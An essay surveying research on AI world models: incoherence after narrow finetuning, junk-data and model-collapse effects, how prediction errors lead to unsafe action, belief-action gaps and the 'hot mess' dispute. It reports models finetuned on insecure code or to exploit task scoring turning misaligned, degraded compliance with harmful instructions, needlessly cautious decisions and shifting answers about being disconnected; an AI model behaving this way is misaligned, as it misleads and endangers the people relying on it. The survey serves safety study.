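Researchers usually report how often a finetuned model gives misaligned answers. That rate can't show whether the model has a distorted but stable view of the world or constantly switches between incompatible views. Describing the model as having a new character or a new set of beliefs assumes that its view is stable, which the rate alone can't establish.

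Graham and colleagues tested this by repeatedly asking models the same 175 short questions. They wrote the questions so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would justify changing the answer. One question was whether it was fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. The models could answer in any way, and a model that refused every time counted as consistent.

They put each question to each model 20 times. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, separating any two answers that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of answers in each group, the measure of incoherence is the entropy

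H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

in units called nats. It is 0 when all 20 answers are compatible. An even split between two positions gives about 0.69, and a 19-to-1 split gives about 0.20. Raising the constant e to the power H turns the score into an effective number of positions, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.2 for the 19-to-1 split.

Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic chat models averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues call these frontier models, but they include small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano. Each model gave 20 compatible answers on at least 71 percent of the questions, so these models rarely contradicted themselves badly.

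The finetuned models, all based on GPT-4.1, scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats worse than it did. The insecure-code model scored about 0.89 nats, equivalent to splitting its answers evenly among roughly 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while GPT-4.1 gave one. The Wolf model was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. Graham and colleagues conclude that it tends to mention Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context, rather than having a coherent Hitler persona.

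The contradictions extended to plain facts. In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 mostly factual questions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, each with three different framings. Neither the insecure-code model nor a model finetuned to exploit how its tasks were scored answered any of the 20 consistently. The unmodified chat models were fully consistent on at least 17. Most of the variation in the finetuned models' answers appeared within a single framing, so it wasn't mainly a reaction to flattery, threats or other cues.

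Some of this incoherence may be ordinary loss of ability. On a test of school mathematics, GPT-4.1 scored 94 percent, the insecure-code model 78 and the score-exploiting model 74, and these two finetuned models were also the most incoherent. But the Wolf model scored 95 percent, so a model can become much less consistent without getting worse at mathematics, and a capability test can miss this kind of damage from finetuning.

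Graham and colleagues tried several repairs. Adding reasoning to the training answers reduced incoherence by 0.16 to 0.33 nats but left the models much less coherent than the unmodified ones. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal coherence, but they ran few trials of this, all on models finetuned to give politically slanted answers about economics. It may not work as well for models finetuned on insecure code.

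The measure could make the unmodified models look more coherent than they are, because Graham and colleagues chose the questions partly by judging which ones have clear answers, and developers train their chat models to answer many of the same questions in a standard way. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is coherent in general. But these choices seem unlikely to explain a model with five identities, and the results suggest that narrow finetuning typically makes a model incoherent before giving it a new, stable picture of the world.

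### Junk text

Training data can be bad without containing many false statements. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of further training on trivial social media posts, using four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

In the main version of the experiment, "junk" meant posts on Twitter (now X) that were shorter than 30 tokens (word fragments) and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no such reactions. Both sets came to roughly 1.2 million tokens, a tiny amount for language model training. After training on these posts, every model received the same brief training in following instructions.

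The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The last row measures how readily the model follows harmful instructions, so lower is better there.

| Test | Before | No junk | Half junk | All junk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 52.3 |
| Tracking variables in a long text | 98.3 | 86.3 | 59.4 | 22.4 |
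| Following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The comparison posts also made the model worse, so the fair comparison is between the "no junk" and "all junk" columns, where the gaps are still large. Popularity mattered separately from length. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the science score fell by 16.6 points, compared with 10 points when they selected by length alone. They don't have a full explanation for this.

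In a second version, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as junk if they had superficial topics or a clickbait style. The effects were smaller. Once at least 20 percent of the posts were of better quality, the reasoning scores returned to the level of the comparison group.

The models failed on science questions mainly because they skipped the reasoning, so it would be misleading to call the result a distorted world model. After the main junk training, the model had learned to write like a short post, and in 84 percent of its failures it answered without thinking first. It apparently still had some of the necessary knowledge, because after repeated criticism from a stronger model it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When it had to criticise itself, its error rate rose.

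Further training repaired only part of the damage. After training on instruction data with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17.3 points below its original science score. Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study. It covers one platform and four models, and training on much more clean data might repair more of the damage.

When people rely on a system, skipped reasoning can be as dangerous as a false belief. A false belief about a drug makes the system wrong about that drug, but skipping steps can make it wrong about anything complicated.

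### Text written by other models

As AI-written text spreads online, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) argues that this can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models passes its errors to the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

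Sampling alone can make models lose rare events. Suppose an event makes up one in 10,000 of the original examples, and the next model trains on 10,000 examples generated at the same frequencies. The chance that none of them contains the event is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. If the event is missing, a model that copies frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. If this process repeats for long enough, only one outcome remains.

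Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. They finetuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, finetuned the next model on that dataset, and so on. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Finetuning on the real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They report a loss in performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later generations received none of the original data, and only a minor loss when each generation received a random 10 percent of it.

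Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled claims about architecture. The ninth-generation model, given the same passage, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The speed of collapse is uncertain. The 2024 paper *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* proves that in simple settings, the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text, so the model forgets rare words first. The paper concludes that forgetting is slow in these settings.

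The best-known reply is that the experiments discarded data that a real developer would keep. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Errors grew when they replaced the previous data with each generation's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

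They also proved this for a simple kind of statistical model. If new data replaces old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulates, the i-th generation adds an error proportional to only 1/i², because its mistakes are diluted in a growing dataset. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations there are.

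Accumulating data didn't fully protect models that generate images of faces. Their errors grew much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, but the pictures still lost rarer details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with a different design and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

Later research mostly supports the reply. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies find that errors stay bounded when developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. It is less clear how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that requires a "non-negligible portion", and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites another that requires a high enough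 ratio. A developer with access to the original data can probably avoid collapse, but someone who trains a small model entirely on another model's output has less protection.

Early collapse produces a distorted world model that average scores may not reveal. A medical model could answer nearly all questions well but have lost information about a rare, dangerous reaction to a common drug. Its answers could still be perfectly consistent, because nothing in the remaining data would contradict them.

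### Where consistent errors come from

Claim 1 therefore holds more firmly for some kinds of bad data than for others. Training partly filters out scattered falsehoods, especially in larger models and where the right answer remains the most common one, but the model learns most of the consistent falsehoods. Krestnikov points out that coordinated errors would also get past data-cleaning methods that rely on errors being diverse.

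Errors can be consistent without malice. Typing mistakes by many clerks tend to scatter, but a thermometer that always reads one degree low pushes every record the same way, as does an outdated price list or a form that gives two illnesses the same code. Consistent errors could do more damage to a hospital's model than scattered ones, even if there are fewer of them.

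## How a bad world model leads to unpredictable action

Claim 2 is that a bad world model leads a system to act harmfully. If a hospital's AI system has learned a wrong drug dose from a badly designed form, the error can harm someone only by changing what the system does or recommends.

An agent can use its world model to predict the result of each possible action, then choose based on those predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that predict one step ahead, models that predict several steps ahead to compare plans, and models that revise themselves when their predictions fail.

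### From observation to action

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveyed the safety of systems that work this way. They divide the process into six stages:

1. The system receives data and observations.
2. It estimates the current state of the world, partly from memory.
3. It predicts what would follow from different actions.
4. It evaluates those predictions and picks a plan.
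5. It carries out the plan.
6. It records the result, which may change its later estimates or the model itself.

Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. The robot's estimate of the current state no longer includes the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in carrying out the plan then leaves too little time to stop. They assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, so they attribute this one to the state estimate rather than the later delay.

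Many errors in a world model don't change what the system does. Suppose the risk of a crash is 1 percent on one route and 3 percent on another. A planner that doubles both figures still picks the safer route, but one that lowers only the second figure to 0.5 percent picks the more dangerous route. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how safely a system will act.

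The individual links in this chain have decent experimental support, mostly from simulations, where a broken constraint causes no actual injury. But Wang and colleagues found few studies that follow an error from a prediction to its consequences.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model's training data may hardly constrain its output in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a small delivery vehicle needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, and its model has learned from tests at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. The true formula fits those tests, but so does

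v²/2 + c(v − 1)(v − 2)(v − 3)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three speeds. If c happens to be −0.2, the model's prediction at 2.5 metres per second is wrong by less than 8 centimetres. At 6 metres per second, it predicts a stopping distance of 6 metres when the true distance is 18.

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, give unrepresentative data and overfitting as the two main reasons why learned systems are unpredictable. An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They add that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten conditions each have ten possible levels, there are 10 billion combinations, and a million examples cover at most one in 10,000 of them.

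Gaps of this kind are easy to miss. A dataset may contain thousands of recordings of a junction but almost none of a car reversing there, so the model's prediction of what happens when a car reverses is a guess, even though the junction is familiar. Operators can confine the system to conditions its data covers and hand control to a person outside them, but they need a way to recognise unfamiliar conditions, and the model's own confidence may be misleading in exactly those conditions.

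### Errors that build on each other

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent.

This calculation assumes that the system can't recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that each step adds 1 centimetre of error to a robot's estimate of its position, and that a fraction k of the earlier error survives:

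new error = k × old error + 1 centimetre.

With k = 1, the error reaches 1 metre after 100 steps. If the robot can use landmarks to remove a tenth of the old error at each step, k is 0.9 and the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. If being slightly lost makes the robot more likely to get further lost, k is greater than 1, and at k = 1.05 the error after 100 steps is about 26 metres. The taxi networks that failed after a few detours seem closer to the last case, since each detour took them further from the routes they had learned.

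Errors can also build up before a system acts, because when planning it uses each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. Planning only a few steps ahead and then observing again reduces this buildup, but the system can then miss hazards further off.

### Choosing the flattering error

Planning can make a model's errors worse because the planner picks whichever action the model rates most highly. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the system's estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner will pick the action with the largest error, and so overestimate its value by about 1.5 on average. The overestimate grows as the planner considers more actions, reaching about 2.5 with 100 actions.

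The overestimate is harmless in this example because all ten actions are equally good, but it can lead to worse choices when the actions the system understands poorly are also worse. Suppose a system knows that a familiar action has a value of 0, and nine unfamiliar actions each have a true value of −1, with the same estimation errors as before. Each unfamiliar action has about a 16 percent chance of looking better than the familiar one. The chance that at least one does, leading the system to choose a worse action, is about 79 percent.

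One safeguard is to lower the system's value estimates for actions it is uncertain about. If it subtracts 1 from its estimate for each unfamiliar action, its chance of choosing one of them falls to about 19 percent. But the system then has to estimate its own uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which unreliable uncertainty estimates impaired a model's performance. They also point out that caution about an action's value can't make up for a hazard that the designers left out of the system's objective.

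### One fault in many copies

Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 robots fail each day, and the chance that more than 30 fail is less than one in a million. If all the robots run the same model and their only fault is one they share, then all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is still 10 a day, but a repair crew that can handle 30 failures, which is enough when failures are independent, is far too small for the day when every robot fails.

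Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it also undermines backup systems. If three models are each wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 1 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems in which one model both proposes and scores actions, since shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together. Safeguards include updating a few machines at a time and using separately built models, though models that learned from the same consistent errors may still agree even if different companies built them.

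### Taking one's own output as evidence

A system can also distort its world model by treating its own past actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with a game in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows which box contains the prize always opens that box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert correctly infers that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

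Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it calculates

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1.

The right answer is 1/2, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is. The model would have assigned the same probability to box 2 if it had picked that one.

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the system's own action as an intervention, which they write as do(action):

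P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2.

The system can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice of box. Applying this correction requires knowing what causes what. The problem doesn't arise if the system can see everything relevant that the expert saw.

A system often has less information than the expert it learned from. For example, a medical model might learn from the records of doctors who had examined their patients, but have only written notes to work from itself. If it tentatively recommended a heart drug and the recommendation went into the patient's record, the model could later treat that record as evidence of heart disease. Labelling machine-written entries would help if the model had learned to treat them differently.

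Wang and colleagues describe a related fault in record-keeping. Suppose a car's driving system proposes to accelerate, an emergency brake overrides it, and the car stops safely. If the log pairs the proposal with the safe stop, the next version of the model may learn that accelerating in that situation is safe. Simulations suggest that how developers label such interventions affects what a system learns, but Wang and colleagues cite no direct evidence that mislabelled records have made a retrained world model physically dangerous.

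### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call a system unpredictable for different reasons, and a safeguard that works against one kind of unpredictability can be useless against another.

Some systems give different answers to the same input. A language model may sample its words at random, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that some models' output also depends on an internal state that earlier inputs have changed. Running a system several times and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three runs is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. It is also useful to ask a person when the runs disagree.

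A system may instead give the same answer every time to one input and a very different answer to a nearly identical one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid of walls. They added one sentence to the model's reasoning that endorsed its second-choice move. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, the added sentence changed the choice every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence changed the choice in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed it less than 10 percent of the time. Repeating an identical input can't reveal this sensitivity, so testers have to vary the wording or add noise and check whether the answer changes.

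A system can also behave consistently and still surprise its operators. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars avoided obstacles, as their makers intended, but their model didn't include the fact that a gull will move if a car edges forward. The developers later added it. Repeated runs or slight rewording wouldn't have exposed the gap, because the cars would have stopped each time. Small-scale trials in new places, monitoring after release and checks against independent sources of information help because they compare the system's model with the world.

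An incoherent world model is more likely to make a system behave differently between runs or on similar inputs. A distorted but consistent one tends to cause steady errors that operators didn't foresee. Steady errors are easier to fix once someone notices them, but people have less reason to check for them when the system seems reliable.

### Whether models act on what they say they believe

The account so far assumes that a system acts on its picture of the world. In several experiments from 2026, whether language models did so depended on how capable they were.

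Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then tested whether a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its other answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was much less accurate for the less capable models.

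The weaker models also changed their decisions when only the presentation changed. Suppose a model can bet that a patient has kidney disease, winning 2 points if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/3. An instruction to act whenever the probability exceeds 33.3 percent should therefore lead to the same choices. The weaker models' choices differed systematically between such versions, and models often required a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

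*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found an even looser connection between beliefs and actions in an experiment with card games. It tested models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. On average, their stated beliefs were further from the correct ones than those of a program that never updated its beliefs. The Qwen and Mistral models' actions followed their stated beliefs only somewhat more often than chance, and the OLMo model's actions did so no more often than chance.

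A mismatch between belief and action doesn't always mean that the action is worse. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability had contained everything the model used, the diagnosis would have added no information about the patient's true condition. It did add information in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, so the models' actions reflected some knowledge that their stated probabilities left out. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, although some of the smaller averages could be zero.

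The mismatch was starker in the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, where in three cases chosen as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap between its actions and its estimated beliefs from 0.467 to 0.268, on a scale derived from its own choices. Yet its position became harder to read from its internal activity after reasoning, so the improvement probably didn't come from a clearer picture of the grid. The experiment tested one model in one simple layout, and the researchers could only estimate what it believed.

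Some of the reported mismatch between what models say and what they do may come from poor measurement. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had language models play poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When a program extracted the decisions from the models' free text, 22 to 26 percent didn't match the move. When the models had to label their decisions explicitly, the rate was 0.7 to 1.8 percent. The main problem arose earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In about a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's classifiable errors, the model stated a correct rule and plausible numbers, then made a decision that broke the rule. Of these 218 decisions, 99.5 percent were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate of these errors.

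A weak system doesn't reliably act on its false beliefs, which may sometimes prevent harm but also makes the system harder to supervise. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, one stated probability captured over 90 percent of what could be predicted from all the other answers, but it was significantly less predictive for weak models. An operator who hears a weak model state a correct belief therefore learns less about what it will do next than they would with a strong model.

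### Errors that do no harm

Bad world models often lead to actions that are only useless or annoying. A robot with a very inaccurate map may bump into a wall and stop. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that smeared animal faeces around a house in Florida, and a self-driving car that might splash pedestrians because its model ignores puddles. They suspect that many side effects are more than trivial but not critical to safety.

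Confused AI systems are unlikely to cause harms that take many correct steps. If a plan needs ten particular actions in a row and a system has a one in ten chance of picking each, it will complete the plan by accident about once in 10 billion attempts. But a single wrong act can be enough to give a patient a fatal dose. If 1 percent of a system's decisions are wrong and one in 1,000 of the wrong ones injures somebody, a system that makes a million decisions a day will injure about ten people daily.

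The objection also leaves out mildly distorted models, which people are less likely to switch off. A vehicle that steers and brakes well will still drive smoothly to the edge if its map shows a bridge that has been demolished. A cautious or useless act can also be unsafe, since a system that runs a ventilator or a power grid can kill people by failing to act.

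## Whether more capable systems are more coherent

If AI systems contradict themselves less as they become more capable, incoherence is mainly a problem of weak systems and could be reduced by replacing them with better ones. Otherwise, upgrading won't help, and the danger of incoherence doesn't come from a system's weakness. The experiments by Smolin and Wilder suggest that more capable systems are more coherent, since the effect of presentation on a model's choices largely disappeared in the strongest model. The best-known research on the question seems at first to suggest that they are not.

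### The hot mess conjecture

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that a very capable AI would more likely be a "hot mess" that undermines itself, as people often do.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five people then ranked them by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, all without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, later used the survey as one line of evidence.

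This evidence is weak because it consists of eleven people's opinions about the entities, not observations of how the entities behaved. The raters also agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. A fox may seem less coherent than a worm partly because people understand fewer of the fox's reasons.

Even if the raters were right, an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. If its raw ability triples while the share it directs at a given goal falls from 90 to 60 percent, the total ability it directs at that goal still doubles.

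### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with a measurement. They ran a model many times on the same question and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. The measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

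error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers 2, 2, 2 and 2. Its average is 2, so bias² is 4, variance is 0 and error-incoherence is 0. If it answers 0, 4, 0 and 4 instead, the average and bias² stay the same, but each answer is now 2 away from the average, so variance is 4 and error-incoherence is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If it answers −2, 2, −2 and 2, the average is the right answer, so bias² is 0 and error-incoherence is 1.

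This differs from having an incoherent world model. A system that always gives the same false answer scores 0, even if that answer contradicts everything else it says. The score also describes the mix of errors rather than their number, so a nearly perfect model can still score 1.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments, run in summer 2025, tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tests were two multiple-choice exams, GPQA and the broader MMLU; SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing bugs in real software; and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

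The clearest finding is that, on every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Bias and variance both rose with reasoning length on GPQA, but variance rose faster. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives an extreme case as an illustration, in which Sonnet 4 switched on almost every run between two opposite answers about being disconnected.

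The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models were generally more accurate. Their error-incoherence was lower than that of smaller models on the easy questions but higher on the hardest group. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

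A separate experiment trained tiny networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The smaller networks stopped making progress after a while, which lowered their variance, so a weak system can score as more coherent simply because it gets stuck.

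Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence. In the example with answers of 0, 4, 0 and 4, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and leave the bias unchanged, so the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, combining up to 32 answers. But an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment can't average that action with others.

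They took the results as a sign that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a user called RobertM argued that the paper switched between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence score of almost exactly 1, although its answers are nearly perfect. A broken model that gives the same output for every input would count as extremely coherent. Neither score is much evidence of whether the model could pursue a goal.

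RobertM also objected to the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent "in several settings". In most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. With Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. One of the paper's authors pointed out in reply that error-incoherence rose with capability in both the survey and the experiment with tiny networks. I think RobertM has the stronger argument. The survey only measured opinions, and the tiny networks are far from any system in use. The remaining evidence comes from the language models, and their results were mixed.

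RobertM also argues that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined towards some other goal. This distinction matters a great deal for predictions about AI systems that might turn against people, but less for accidents, since a vehicle that can't follow the right route may do as much damage as one heading somewhere else.

The authors accepted part of the criticism. Replying to RobertM's critique, one of them agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for AI alignment. The revised abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier one used "incoherence". The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than simply evidence as in the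 first version.

The first version of the post warned that incoherent AI isn't safe and that industrial accidents can cause serious harm, which bears directly on low-capability systems. The revised list of implications replaces this warning with a paragraph on the limits of the method. RobertM dismissed the warning as filler, but nothing in the criticism cast doubt on whether it was true.

### Long reasoning and hard questions

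Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so question difficulty, rather than the reasoning itself, might explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length.

Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting a model's runs on each question into longer and shorter groups at that question's median length. On GPQA, the two groups were almost equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs.

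This isn't conclusive, because a short argument may support only one answer to a question while longer arguments support several. For example, a short line of reasoning about a patient's cough might lead to a cold, while longer ones might lead to any of several rarer diseases. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers even if reasoning didn't tend to make the model inconsistent.

Operators could still use the association, since an unusually long run is a sign that the answer might have been different on another run. The association doesn't imply that operators should make models reason less. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget through the models' own settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

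### Why the score can rise as a model improves

A more basic problem is that error-incoherence can go up just because a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question wrongly with probability q. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the target is 1 and the model's average is 1 − q. Bias² is then q², variance is q(1 − q), and the total error is q, so

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q.

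A model that is wrong 40 percent of the time scores 0.6. If it improves until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, it scores 0.99, even though it now almost never contradicts itself.

This formula fits the version of the measure that Hägele and colleagues applied to software tests, and another based on squared errors in probabilities. Their main version for multiple-choice questions uses logarithms, and Graham and colleagues found that it gives even odder results. If each run answers with a single letter, the score is about 1 whenever the right answer is the most common one, however rare the mistakes are. Graham and colleagues showed this by scoring made-up sets of nine answers with the original paper's code.

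| Nine answers to a question with three options | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- |
| Right eight times, wrong once | 1.000 |
| Right once, the same wrong answer eight times | 0.125 |
| Right four times, one wrong answer three times, the other twice | 0.997 |
| Each of the three options three times | 0.940 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but the one that is usually right gets the highest possible score. It even scores higher than the model in the last row, whose answers are spread evenly.

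The paper doesn't average these scores across questions, which might have made the problem less serious. It adds up the variance on all the questions and divides by the total error:

error-incoherence = Σ q(1 − q) / Σ q.

Suppose a weak model takes a test of 100 yes/no questions. It always gets 50 of them wrong, and on each of the other 50 it is wrong 10 percent of the time. Its total variance is 4.5 and its total error is 55, and dividing the first by the second gives a score of 0.08. A better model always gets 10 questions wrong and 40 right, and on each of the other 50 it is wrong 5 percent of the time. Its variance is about 2.4 and its error is 12.5, for a score of 0.19. The better model departs from its usual answer half as often as the weak one, but its score is more than twice as high. The logarithmic version gives almost the same scores, about 0.09 and 0.20.

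The score rises here because a model has fewer questions that it always gets wrong as it improves, and those questions add to the total error but not to the variance. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the paper's main trend on hard questions.

With this way of averaging, though, the score doesn't always rise when a model improves. Suppose a model always gets 10 questions wrong and guesses on 50 others. If it learns to answer those 50 correctly 90 percent of the time, its score falls from 0.36 to 0.30. Whether the score rises or falls depends on which mistakes disappear first, which may be why it fell on easy questions and rose on hard ones.

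Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the paper's data from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with four other measures:

- how widely the answers to a question are spread, measured by entropy
- how often two runs on the same question disagree
- how often a run departs from the model's most common answer
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. The same was true on GPQA.

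These measures are biased too, because a model that is nearly always right can't contradict itself very often. Some of the improvement is therefore a by-product of accuracy. But people who rely on a system have good reason to care how often it contradicts itself, and by that standard the larger models were more coherent. The share of error that comes from variance matters for the narrower purpose of choosing a safeguard. If weak models have more questions that they always get wrong, asking them the same question several times will catch a smaller share of their errors.

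### Preferences that fit one scale

Research on AI preferences also appears to show coherence improving with capability. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), whose work Graham and colleagues summarise, gave models thousands of choices between two options. They then tested how well a single scale of value could account for each model's choices. In the kind of statistical model that they fitted, each option has an average value μ and some random variation with standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing A over B is

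P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of values can fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as models got larger.

A good fit shows that a model's choices are orderly, but not that they come from stable values. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) tested for stability by making small, controlled changes to the options. A model that prefers a $100 voucher to a book, for example, should also prefer a $120 voucher to the book. They found that models at every level of capability often failed tests of this kind, where one option gained more of what made it attractive.

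Some of the apparent preferences may also come from the test format. In one test, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose which nation's citizens to save. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time. A model that has no preference but must name a nation may follow a weak association with the country's name, and a larger model might do so more consistently without having clearer values.

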